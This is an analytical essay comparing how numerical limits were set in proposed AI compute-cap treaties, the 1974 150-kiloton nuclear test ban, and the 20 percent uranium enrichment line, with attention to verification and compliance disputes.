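| What the draft limits | Number | Rule above it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | Below the level at which they expect danger with 2025 methods, with room for better methods |
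| Further training, including of models that predate the agreement | 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden | Nobody can recall published models, but governments can prevent large changes to them |
| Training a model, at a lower level | 10^22 FLOP | Report in advance, get approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and use only listed methods | Hobbyists will not reach it by accident, and models of this size have seemed harmless |
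| Chips in one cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | Keep them in a declared, monitored facility | Few individuals own this many, and reaching 10^24 with them would take too long to be practical |

The number of chips is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of 10,000 chips will be fairly easy to find and that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They chose 16 partly because a lower number would be even harder to enforce, though they say the parties might have to reduce it to eight.

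MIRI says the draft's numbers in general "should still be treated only as guesses". Besides the gamble on 10^24 FLOP, it acknowledges another on 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would check runs above 10^22 FLOP for forbidden new methods, but nobody would check smaller ones, so the draft relies on secret research never making 10^22 FLOP enough for a superintelligence.

MIRI also points out that the number depends on the aim. It hopes the systems it wants to prevent lie above today's best models, but someone worried about unemployment might want a cap low enough that no new model surpasses the existing ones.

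MIRI derives 10^24 from considerations like these, without a probability distribution or a dollar cost for a miss. The invented example above also gives 10^24, but that is no evidence for MIRI's limit, because very different beliefs lead to the same number. If the spread is one order of magnitude and a miss costs $20 trillion, 10^24 is the best limit when the midpoint, which the danger point is equally likely to lie above or below, is 10^26. If the spread is two orders of magnitude, the midpoint has to be 10^27.3 for 10^24 to remain the best limit. If the spread is one order but a miss costs a hundred times as much, the midpoint has to be 10^27.7. Governments could therefore agree on 10^24 while disagreeing about the danger. This would make the treaty easier to sign, but could cause trouble when new evidence arrived and they had to decide whether to raise or lower the limit.

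### Whether 16 chips could reach the cap

MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The draft treaty gives an H100 a speed of 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the time is

10^24 / (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 731 days.

The two-year figure from Scher and colleagues assumes 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The figure can look like a mistake because 16-bit numbers at full utilization would give the same result, and real training runs never achieve full utilization. The run would take four years with 16-bit numbers at 50 percent utilization, or one year with 8-bit numbers at full utilization.

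The figure is sound, but it applies only to a cheater who stays at 16 chips. MIRI thinks a two-year run might be detected because no run has lasted that long, but it also says clusters of this size probably cannot be monitored reliably. With 1,000 hidden chips, the same run would take 12 days. Protection therefore depends mostly on finding larger clusters, and Koopmanschap and Barten's results suggest that even a 1,000-chip cluster would be difficult to find.

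### Objections to MIRI's cap

MIRI's cap of 10^24 is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American ones, so opponents can say it would ban models that no regulator considers risky enough to examine closely. Belfield also describes 10^26 as a threshold that should rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems, whereas a cap on dangerous ability has to fall as methods improve. But legislators placed the existing thresholds near the frontier as triggers for scrutiny, so they are weak evidence that 10^24 is too strict for a cap.

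Scher and colleagues cite precedents for setting limits below what countries already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each. MIRI's draft is less demanding in one respect, since countries could keep the models they have. But unlike those treaties, it would restrict research that could have civilian uses almost everywhere in the economy.

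A more serious objection comes from the models that already exist. MIRI's *Summary* reports an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP. None of them caused a catastrophe. If this shows that the danger point was above 10^25 with the methods of 2025, a limit below 10^25 at that time would have sacrificed benefits without reducing risk. Removing the part of the first example's distribution below 10^25 makes 10^25 the best limit, which is ten times MIRI's cap.

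However, correcting that figure for two years of delay at a threefold yearly rate brings it down to about 1.1 × 10^24, almost exactly MIRI's number. This is probably the best defense of the cap, and it is close to MIRI's reasoning, which starts from models that seem safe and leaves room for better methods. But at a tenfold yearly rate, the corrected figure would be 10^23, so the cap would be too high. The danger point also depends on whether anyone could build a dangerous model with a given amount of compute, and 30 models without a catastrophe do not prove that nobody could have built one with the same compute.

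The cap also depends on a ban on research. Scher and colleagues expect that without one, the size of cluster inspectors have to find would shrink threefold a year, until ordinary home computers became dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the average rate. A jump like that would use up most of a tenfold margin at once, possibly before inspectors noticed. The research ban may matter more than whether the cap is 10^24 or 10^25, but it is much harder to verify because researchers can work on ideas without a data center.

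Even a perfectly enforced training cap would not prevent every danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report, acknowledges that substantial danger will probably come from post-training or from running existing models. It still prioritizes limits on large training runs because countries that do not trust each other could agree on them and check them more easily than detailed safety rules. MIRI's draft partly addresses the remaining danger with a separate limit on further training, but it would let people run existing models without limit.

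### Other proposed numbers

The cap of 10^24 FLOP is older than MIRI's draft. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed forbidding systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulating those above 10^21. Miotti calls these thresholds "imperfect proxies" that will need to fall as methods improve, and would require a review at least once a year, but does not explain the choice of either number.

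Miotti's treaty is stricter than MIRI's in two ways. It bans possessing and using systems above the cap as well as developing them, so countries would have had to stop using GPT-4. It was also written two years earlier, and methods improved in between, so the same cap permits considerably more capable models under MIRI's treaty than it did when Miotti wrote.

The "pause button" paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues mentions 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster, but only as examples of what regulatory proposals often cite, and it describes them as levels that lead to closer scrutiny. Within a year, Koopmanschap, who helped write that paper, and Barten had apparently turned the first example into a proposed cap, listing 10^25 FLOP as the level above which the paper would prohibit training.

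Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Four of them specify thresholds: MIRI's draft, the pause button paper, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025), and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Training monitored or licensed above | Computing speed of a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | No number |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitored above 16 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second |
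| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | No number | 10^20 FLOP per second, as an example |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licensed above 10^17 FLOP per second, forbidden above 10^19 |
| *Keep the Future Human*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licensed above 10^18 FLOP per second, forbidden above 10^20 |

The speed limits back up the limits on total compute by making a forbidden run slow. Under *A Narrow Path*, the fastest legal cluster would need more than three years at full speed to reach the cap of 10^27. Under *Keep the Future Human*, it would need less than four months, which would give inspectors much less time to notice.

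The proposed caps differ by a factor of 1,000, and Miotti's name is on both the lowest and the highest. Part of the difference comes from how the proposals regulate systems below the cap. In the expected-cost calculation, the best cap always lies below the midpoint of the distribution for the danger point, so a cap of 10^27 with no other protection makes sense only to somebody who thinks the danger point is probably higher than that. Both proposals with a cap of 10^27 also require a license from 10^25 upward. If regulators refused licenses for dangerous systems, the cap would matter only for those they failed to recognize. MIRI does not expect regulators to recognize a dangerous system in time, so it sets its cap below 10^25, where the other two proposals would not yet require a license.

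## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

Countries have previously agreed on a binding limit without establishing where serious harm begins. On July 3, 1974, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbids underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. The yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the air, in space and under water. The 150-kiloton limit applied from March 31, 1976, according to the treaty text in the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976).

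### How the leaders reached 150

*Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, before his March 1974 trip to Moscow, that the United States would try to match a threshold to what its seismic instruments could verify and to "the level of testing we wished to permit". Lodal thought the United States could verify with high confidence a limit as low as seismic magnitude 4.5, which corresponds to between 5 and 50 kilotons, depending on how hard the ground is. He called such a treaty "essentially a cosmetic agreement with little real significance".

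By June, Nixon was willing to accept a threshold of at least 100 kilotons, starting no earlier than January 1, 1976, as Kissinger (1974) informed the agencies in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*. Nixon also ordered a program to complete all essential tests above 100 kilotons by that date.

The Soviet ministries wanted a more complicated limit, based on a sliding scale. Roland Timerbaev, a diplomat on the Soviet delegation, later recalled that it would have allowed one or two explosions above 1,000 kilotons, three or four of 500, and so on downward. The delegation dropped the idea, partly because it would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow was willing to accept.

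The negotiators left the choice of yield limit to their leaders. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that it became clear the United States would settle on a limit between 100 and 200 kilotons. Near the end of the talks, the chief American negotiator, Walter Stoessel, asked each member of his team for a number. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted a lower limit than the Defense Department did.

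The State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* mentions a draft of the treaty from June 28, after the summit had begun, that still contained competing American and Soviet wording. Timerbaev's memory of a finished treaty, printed on special paper with a blank space for the figure, therefore cannot be quite right.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the decisive meeting in the Kremlin. Kissinger reported that the American side had proposed 150 kilotons. Brezhnev accepted, calling it "a big concession on our part", and the leaders told their experts to finish the drafting. In the published part of the record, nobody gives a reason for choosing 150.

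### Stories about 50, 200 and 600 kilotons

William Hyland, an American official who attended that meeting, told a more colorful story at an American embassy reception in March 1984, and Timerbaev wrote it in his diary the next day. By this account, the American military wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger objected, and he and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed on 200. Kissinger then decided that 200 was slightly too high and had Nixon propose 150. The Soviet leaders discussed it in another room and accepted. The Soviet interpreter told Timerbaev that when Gromyko kept insisting on 200, Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin told him to sit down and listen.

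The official record does not fit this story well. In it, Kissinger presents the figure of 150, Brezhnev accepts it without leaving the room, and Gromyko does not object. When Brezhnev pauses after "150", Gromyko adds "kilotons". Nobody mentions 200. But Kissinger and Gromyko had met that morning, and the editors left out the end of that conversation, so an earlier agreement on 200 is possible. Hyland was a well-placed witness, but his account reached print secondhand and was already ten years old when Timerbaev wrote it down.

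Hyland's figure of 600 kilotons is the least reliable of the numbers. A summary of the Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974) lists a threshold at seismic magnitude 5.8 and a quota of five tests a year. By a later formula for the main Soviet test area, magnitude 5.8 is about 47 kilotons. Even if soft ground raised this tenfold, as in Lodal's range, it would be about 470 kilotons, still less than 600. Perhaps the quota was for explosions above the threshold, and somebody in the military wanted it to allow tests of 600 kilotons. Hyland would then have been misremembering a real demand.

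Graves, an Army general who then worked on the American nuclear weapons program, remembered the bargaining moving in the opposite direction. In an oral history, he said the first proposal was 50 kilotons and that it rose to 150 after he got the weapons laboratories to show how much a limit of 50 would hamper their designs. He was speaking from memory and taking credit for the result, but 50 kilotons is a plausible starting point because it is the top of the range that Lodal thought verifiable. Graves also remembered winning 18 months for high-yield tests before the limit took effect, which closely matches Nixon's instruction.

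Documents from the time show an American minimum of 100 kilotons in early June and an American proposal of 150 at the summit. They do not explain the move from 100 to 150. The final number is halfway between the 100 and 200 that Ifft mentions, which looks like a compromise, but nobody involved is on record saying it was one.

### The small role of harm

None of these accounts contains an estimate of how much more dangerous a 200-kiloton test would be than a 100-kiloton one. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* shows that the number was tied only loosely even to military need. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger said at the meeting that the difference to the United States between 75 and 150 kilotons was "not very great". Fred Iklé, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned that a higher threshold would eliminate the treaty's advantages and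 that people would see it as no limit at all.

The physics of warheads supported a much lower limit. A modern warhead has a first stage, powered mostly by splitting atoms, that ignites a second stage. Von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine estimated in *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (1987) that the first stage must release about 0.4 kilotons before it gets hot enough to ignite the small amount of fusion fuel that boosts it. At about 10 kilotons, it can efficiently convert its energy into the X-rays that set off the second stage. A 1-kiloton limit would therefore have obstructed the development of new weapons at an early step, while the 150-kiloton limit let designers test both stages. In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted to withhold money for tests above 1 kiloton if the Soviet Union reciprocated, but Congress dropped the measure later that year.

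Some harms did make large tests unattractive. Explosions in Nevada shook buildings in Las Vegas, and some underground tests had leaked radioactive material across national borders. When the government sent the treaty to the Senate in 1976, it argued that limiting the power of tested warheads would reduce the danger of a first strike, a surprise attack intended to destroy the other side's weapons. But Lodal had told Kissinger two years earlier that accuracy mattered more than yield for most of the weapons of interest.

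The limit still constrained testing. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons from 1972 to 1976, and about a dozen American ones. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), which opposed ratification, complained that the MX and Trident II missiles had to carry older warhead designs because engineers could no longer test new ones at full yield. A limit without a scientific basis can thus restrict what countries build. However, the 21 months between signature and the date the limit took effect gave both countries time to finish their largest tests. A similar delay in an AI treaty would encourage developers to complete their largest training runs before the cap applied.

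### Explosions for peaceful purposes

The treaty did not cover nuclear explosions for civilian engineering. The Soviet Union used them to put out oil-well fires, among other things, and was considering using them to dig a canal that would carry water from northern rivers toward Central Asia. An inspector cannot tell from the explosion itself whether it was meant to dig a canal or test a new warhead. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from a later session at the summit records Kissinger telling Gromyko that he did not care whether a peaceful explosion below the threshold was secretly a weapons test, but that one above it could circumvent the agreement.

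Days before the signing, Ifft, Timerbaev and another American solved the problem late one night by leaving the matter to a separate treaty, which took another 18 months to negotiate. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that the Soviet side at one point asked for three explosions a year above 150 kilotons, and that Kissinger answered that this would make verification impossible. The American agencies had meanwhile agreed to accept a lower limit as a substitute for inspection. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*, they would accept a limit of 100 kilotons without observers for explosions that stayed underground, but would insist on observers if the Soviet Union insisted on 150.

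The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which the two countries signed on May 28, 1976, kept the 150-kiloton limit on any single explosion but allowed a group of nearly simultaneous explosions to total up to 1,500 kilotons. Distant instruments register only the total for a group, so the other country could send observers to measure each explosion whenever the total exceeded 150 kilotons.

The two treaties classify nuclear explosions by location, so nobody has to determine their purpose. Any explosion inside a declared weapons test site counts as a weapons test, and any one elsewhere counts as peaceful. An AI agreement that exempted medical models, for example, could copy this by allowing exempt training runs only in listed data centers, where inspectors could check them.

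### One or two slight breaches a year

Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so a country that tries to comply may still exceed the limit. Nixon's instruction of June 1974 therefore allowed for "no more than two unintended and slight breaches" a year. In October 1974, Stoessel reached an oral understanding with the Soviet side about what this meant.

Iklé learned of the understanding more than a year later and called it "too loose" in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* (1976). He predicted criticism in the Senate and serious difficulties in monitoring compliance, and asked for much tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment to them.

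He got only part of what he wanted. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Scowcroft had Stoessel review the understanding with the Soviet side again and planned to make it public at the Senate hearings. One or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not be a violation but would be a cause for concern, and either country could demand consultations. The United States would examine each breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to evade the treaty. But Scowcroft told Stoessel not to commit the United States to any permissible size of breach.

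There is a reasonable argument for leaving the size of an excusable excess undefined. If the two countries had agreed to excuse excesses of up to 10 percent, designers could have treated 165 kilotons as the real limit. But without a figure, neither country could say whether a test of 170 kilotons was only slightly over the limit. Agreements on compute will face the same choice when they allow for miscounting.

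Scowcroft's other decision was harder to reconcile with the tolerance. He allowed American designers to aim for yields of up to 150 kilotons, but asked for measures to make excesses less likely. If a test is as likely to come out above its design yield as below it, about half of all tests designed for exactly 150 kilotons will exceed 150. The table shows what happens if a country carries out ten tests a year at the same design yield. It assumes that actual yields follow a bell curve around the design yield, with a standard deviation of 10 percent, an invented figure.

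| Design yield | Chance that one test exceeds 150 kilotons | Expected breaches in ten tests | Chance of no more than two breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons | 50% | 5.0 | 5% |
| 140 kilotons | 24% | 2.4 | 56% |
| 130 kilotons | 6% | 0.6 | 98% |

A country that ran many tests at the limit would almost certainly use up its two breaches, even if it was honest. It could nearly always stay within the tolerance by designing its tests for 130 kilotons instead. The tolerance therefore worked only for a country that kept its own safety margin or seldom tested near the limit. Neither the treaty nor the oral understanding required such a margin.

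The tolerance also covered only the difference between a test's planned and actual yields. The other government saw neither figure and had to estimate the yield from thousands of kilometers away. These estimates were much less accurate.

### Estimating a yield from far away

An underground explosion sends waves through the earth, as an earthquake does. Seismologists express the strength of the waves that travel through the earth's interior as a magnitude, on a scale where each whole step means ten times as much ground motion. They then convert the magnitude to a yield with a formula they have fitted to explosions of known size. For the southwestern part of Shagan River, the main Soviet test area in Kazakhstan, one such formula is

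*m* = 4.48 + 0.79 × log₁₀ *Y*,

where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons. A test of 150 kilotons should have a magnitude of 4.48 + 0.79 × 2.18, or about 6.20. Turning the formula around gives the yield for a measured magnitude:

*Y* = 10^((*m* − 4.48) / 0.79).

The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. An error of 0.1 changes the yield estimate by about a third, and an error of 0.24 doubles or halves it. In the 1980s, experts usually put the uncertainty at a factor of two, so a test of exactly 150 kilotons could look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons.

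Averaging over many tests partly cancels out chance errors but not an error caused by geology. The United States had calibrated its yield estimates mostly on its own explosions in Nevada, where the rock is softer and absorbs more of the energy. The hard rock in Kazakhstan transmitted more of it, so a Soviet explosion produced stronger distant signals than an American one of the same yield. Estimates based on the Nevada calibration therefore overstated the yields of nearly all Soviet tests.

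The negotiators had foreseen this, so the treaty's protocol required each country to describe the rock at its test sites and report the yields of two past tests in each geologically distinct area, so that the other could calibrate its instruments. The yields had to be at least 15 kilotons and as close to 150 as possible. But the countries would exchange the data only when they ratified the treaty.

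### Charges of cheating

Ratification stalled, and in 1976 both governments promised to observe the limit in the meantime, without the information they needed to verify it. Doubts about Soviet compliance made the Senate less willing to ratify, and without ratification nobody received the data that might have settled those doubts.

Apparent violations appeared almost at once. According to the Heritage Foundation, the Carter administration ordered a new method in 1977 that accounted for the geology of the Soviet site and cut yield estimates roughly in half. Under the formula above, halving the estimates is equivalent to subtracting about 0.24 from each magnitude. The Heritage Foundation saw the new method as a way to explain violations away, while some geophysicists argued that the correction was still too small.

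The Heritage Foundation's best evidence came from comparing Soviet tests with each other, so it did not depend on the size of the correction. Seismologists can compare explosions at the same site quite accurately because geology affects them all in much the same way. Soviet tests after 1978 appeared to be about twice as powerful as those from 1976 to 1978. If the earlier tests were near the 150-kiloton limit, the later ones were near 300 kilotons. The later tests could have been legal only if the Soviet Union had spent more than two years testing at no more than half the limit, which the Heritage Foundation found unbelievable.

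The comparison shows that yields rose, but not that they rose above 150 kilotons. A government that can't predict its own yields exactly, and isn't sure how its rival would read the signals, has good reason to start well below a new limit and move up as it learns. Soviet designers may also have had different weapons to test in those years, a possibility missing from the argument.

By early 1984, President Ronald Reagan had formally reported Soviet violations of arms control agreements to Congress, and the Heritage Foundation counted 15 Soviet tests since 1978 that appeared to be well above the 150-kiloton limit. Ifft writes that scientists could not refute the charges because the same data supported estimates both above and below the limit. By a Soviet tally, the United States sent 13 inquiries about possible excesses between 1976 and January 1985, and the Soviet Union sent eight of its own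 between 1978 and April 1985.

British seismologists, who allowed for the difference in rock more effectively, had estimated lower yields for the Soviet tests. After years of dispute, American officials accepted that the British estimates were more accurate. Better methods also helped, as when Ringdal and Marshall (1989) reanalyzed 96 events at Shagan River using two measures of an explosion's size besides the usual magnitude. But correcting the average bias does not establish the yield of each test, and Ifft says it is still unknown whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit. He adds that outsiders are not sure how often the United States accidentally did so.

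### Measuring at the test site

In 1986, under pressure from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev to accept a complete test ban, Reagan offered to negotiate further limits on testing if the two countries first fixed verification of the existing treaties. Gorbachev agreed. The main American proposal was to measure the explosion from close by, with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a second hole, drilled near the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the rate at which the cable shortens gives the speed of the wave. Close to a nuclear explosion, that speed depends on the yield, and measuring it there avoids the long path through the earth that distorts distant readings.

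In 1988, each country tried out close-in measurement at the other's test site as a way to verify the limit. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on August 17, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on September 14. The explosions were supposed to be between 100 and 150 kilotons. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet side of the experiment, later claimed that the one in Nevada had reached 180, which would have been 20 percent over the limit.

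Sykes and Ekstrom's *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* calculated a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion from two kinds of distant seismic reading. This was very close to the on-site results, and they took it as support for earlier findings that the Soviet Union had complied with the treaty. They estimated a 68 percent chance that the true yield was within a factor of 1.28 of their figure, or between 88 and 145 kilotons.

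That is far better than a factor of two, but it would still leave room for argument. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, a seismic estimate of 113 kilotons leaves about a 13 percent chance that the true yield is above 150. The chance falls below 5 percent only for estimates under about 100 kilotons. A government that demanded that much confidence from distant readings alone would have to treat a large share of legal tests as doubtful.

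Under the new protocol, which the countries signed on June 1, 1990, each had to announce every test in advance. For tests above 35 kilotons, the other country could send inspectors, and above 50 kilotons it could measure the yield from a nearby hole. It could also use three seismic stations inside the testing country. Both thresholds were well below the 150-kiloton cap, so inspectors could measure a test announced at 60 kilotons and find out if it was really 160. On-site measurement also addressed the Heritage Foundation's objection to the original data exchange, that a cheating government could report false yields for its calibration tests.

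With these protocols in place, the Senate consented unanimously to both treaties on September 25, 1990, as van der Vink and Paine record, and they entered into force on December 11. The negotiators had written the 1974 treaty in about five weeks, but it took another 16 years to make its 150-kiloton limit verifiable enough to ratify. Soviet teams monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992, but American teams never monitored a Soviet test under the treaty because Gorbachev halted Soviet testing in 1991.

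## The 20 percent line for uranium and the significant quantity

Nuclear controls separate low-enriched from highly enriched uranium at 20 percent enrichment. Enrichment is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent, ordinary power reactors use fuel of 3 to 5 percent, and weapon-grade uranium is typically above 90 percent. Unlike the 150-kiloton limit, the 20 percent line began with technical advice, but governments later dropped a condition attached to that advice.

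### A memorandum from 1954

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to share nuclear technology with other countries for peaceful purposes. The United States planned to export research reactors, which produce neutrons for science and medicine, partly so that American companies could later sell power reactors to the same customers. In August 1954 the National Security Council specified that the fuel should be "of less than weapons grade", but nobody had officially defined that term.

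In *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, Brown and Glaser trace the answer to a memorandum that Lawrence Hafstad wrote later that year. Hafstad directed reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission and relied on information from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. He considered uranium enriched to 10 percent "safe in any quantity". He would also allow exports of uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, but only if the total amount in any one country stayed below a ceiling that fell as enrichment rose.

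Hafstad favored a limit above 10 percent for the reactors' benefit. American research reactors used fuel enriched to about 93 percent. A reactor running on 20 percent fuel instead would need 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235, which he thought "should not result in large sacrifice in cost or usefulness". Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) write in *Science* that the commission accepted 20 percent partly because it worried that a lower enrichment would make reactors more expensive.

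So the weapons laboratory's information supported a limit of 10 percent, but the needs of reactor customers supported 20, and the ceiling on how much a country could hold was supposed to compensate for the higher limit. That ceiling left little safety margin. Hafstad admitted that a country holding the maximum amount could in theory make one weapon, although he thought this would take "the utmost ingenuity".

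### How the ceiling disappeared

The ceiling depended on a forecast of what customers would buy. Hafstad expected most of them to want very small reactors and thought most of the material could be enriched to 10 percent or less if necessary. He proposed an initial allocation of 100 kilograms of uranium-235 for the whole world, enough for "three to perhaps fifty" reactors.

Customers preferred uranium enriched to 20 percent, and American companies sold them much larger reactors than he had expected. One such reactor could bring a country close to the ceiling, and the country would exceed the ceiling once it refueled the reactor and stored the used fuel on site. Germany and Japan, which were each building more than one research facility, would have exceeded it quickly.

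In 1958 the United States abandoned the 20 percent limit as well and began exporting weapon-grade fuel. Brown and Glaser report that these exports reached almost 2.7 tons in 1967 and nearly 18 tons in total by 1978. The Soviet Union also exported such fuel, because both governments used research reactors to win allies. The two countries supplied about forty states without nuclear weapons, according to *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* by IPFM, an international group of nuclear experts.

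India's first nuclear test, in 1974, made governments worry about proliferation again. The United States revived the 20 percent limit for new reactors, and in 1978 it started a program to develop lower-enriched fuels for existing ones. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States and Russia worked together to convert the reactors they had exported so that they would run on fuel enriched to 19.75 percent, but nobody revived the ceiling on the amount each country could hold.

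### From an export rule to an international standard

The line also entered American security rules, without the ceiling on quantity. Kemp and colleagues report that the Atomic Energy Commission organized a new study in the mid-1960s, which led to rules that exempted any quantity of uranium enriched below 20 percent. The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, adopted the same line in its 1979 rule on physical protection.

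The reasons remain classified, but Kemp and colleagues suggest several. Few reactors used uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, each held little of it, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several at once. The industry representatives who advised the commission also expected future reactors to run on plutonium, a much more attractive weapon material, which would have made the extra risk seem unimportant.

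The international standard could still have been different. In 1977 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was working out how closely to monitor each kind of civilian nuclear material. In a cable that October, the US State Department put the boundary for the most sensitive uranium at 10 percent enrichment but said the United States would accept 20 percent. It opposed a separate category for uranium between 10 and 20 percent.

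*US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles* (Shea and Smith, 1978) gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its staff's objections to the cable, which drew the line at 10 percent. The staff saw no explanation for departing from the 20 percent used domestically, and wanted the United States to argue for 20 percent abroad unless someone provided one. They also wrote that low-enriched uranium could not be used directly in a weapon in any quantity. By Hafstad's reckoning, this was true of uranium enriched up to 10 percent, but not up to 20. Less than 25 years after Hafstad's memorandum, officials responsible for nuclear security were treating its conditional number as unconditional.

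The IAEA settled on 20 percent. Its first safeguards glossary, in 1980, classified uranium enriched below that level as "indirect-use" material, which needs further enrichment before anyone can make a weapon from it. An international study of the nuclear fuel cycle published the same year called 20 percent "a fully adequate isotopic barrier". The table compares the original rule, the present rule and the change that Kemp and colleagues propose.

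| Enrichment | Hafstad, 1954 | IAEA today | Kemp and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Export in any quantity | Indirect use | Suitable for power reactors |
| 10% to 20% | Export only below a ceiling for each country | Indirect use, with no ceiling | Above 10 to 12 percent, keep it out of power reactors or guard large amounts like highly enriched uranium |
| 20% and above | No export | Direct use | No change |

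An AI treaty could lose a condition in the same way. If negotiators copied the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold but left out the Commission's power to give smaller models the same classification, the treaty's rule would be weaker than the EU's.

### The dispute over fuel just below the line

For decades the missing ceiling hardly mattered, because research reactors used small amounts. But many new power reactor designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU. Kemp and colleagues use the term for uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent uranium-235, while the American Nuclear Society starts the range at 5 percent. Most designers prefer 19.75 percent, because more uranium-235 makes a reactor easier to design and the rules become much stricter at 20 percent. The American government is supporting two demonstration reactors that would each use several tons of HALEU.

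Kemp and colleagues argue that the practical limit for weapons lies below 20 percent. They cite the 1954 findings and the 1984 congressional testimony of J. Carson Mark, a former head of the Los Alamos division that designed weapons, who put it at 10 percent. They make three proposals:

- The government should restrict fuel for power reactors to less than 10 to 12 percent. Many designs could still go ahead, with "only modest economic consequences".
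- If reactors use higher enrichments, operators should have to protect large amounts well enough to prevent theft. The present standard aims only to detect it early.
- Experts from the weapons laboratories should review the risk, and an independent body should check their work. The Department of Energy has a conflict of interest, because it is spending billions of dollars to promote the fuel.

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, rejected the lower limit in an open letter. It pointed out that research reactors have used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence that anyone tried to divert it. It also argued that Kemp and colleagues had understated how hard it would be to turn reactor fuel into a weapon, and that any change to the international standard should go through the IAEA rather than be made by the United States alone.

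The safety record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it shows only that safeguards worked for reactors that held little fuel, and the dispute is about tons. The argument against the United States acting alone is stronger. If it lowered its limit and other suppliers did not, customers could buy 19.75 percent fuel elsewhere, and American inspectors and guards would have less influence over how those customers protected it. Kemp and colleagues reply in effect that an American decision would set an example for the countries now planning to make the fuel, including Britain and France.

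The society also objected that Kemp and colleagues wanted a review but had already decided the result. The objection is fair, because they say a key outcome of the study should be a new, lower limit, which an independent reviewer would normally be left to decide. *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium* (2024) also criticizes their article, calling it one-sided for exaggerating the danger and ignoring how the new reactors could reduce carbon emissions. It says a review is reasonable but would probably not recommend a lower limit.

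Both sides therefore supported a review, although they expected different results. In January 2025 Jill Hruby, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American nuclear weapons, announced that the agency was "finalizing plans" to commission a report from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. She added, in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (2025), that the agency's existing assessments of the fuel were largely classified. The Trump administration took office later that month. IPFM still expected the study to go ahead, while Maize, in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*, reported that the nuclear industry was resisting it.

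By October 2026 there was no public sign that the National Academies had begun the study. One of their 2026 webinars on nuclear energy, *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, is about designing reactors to resist proliferation, but a webinar can't replace a risk assessment by people with access to classified data.

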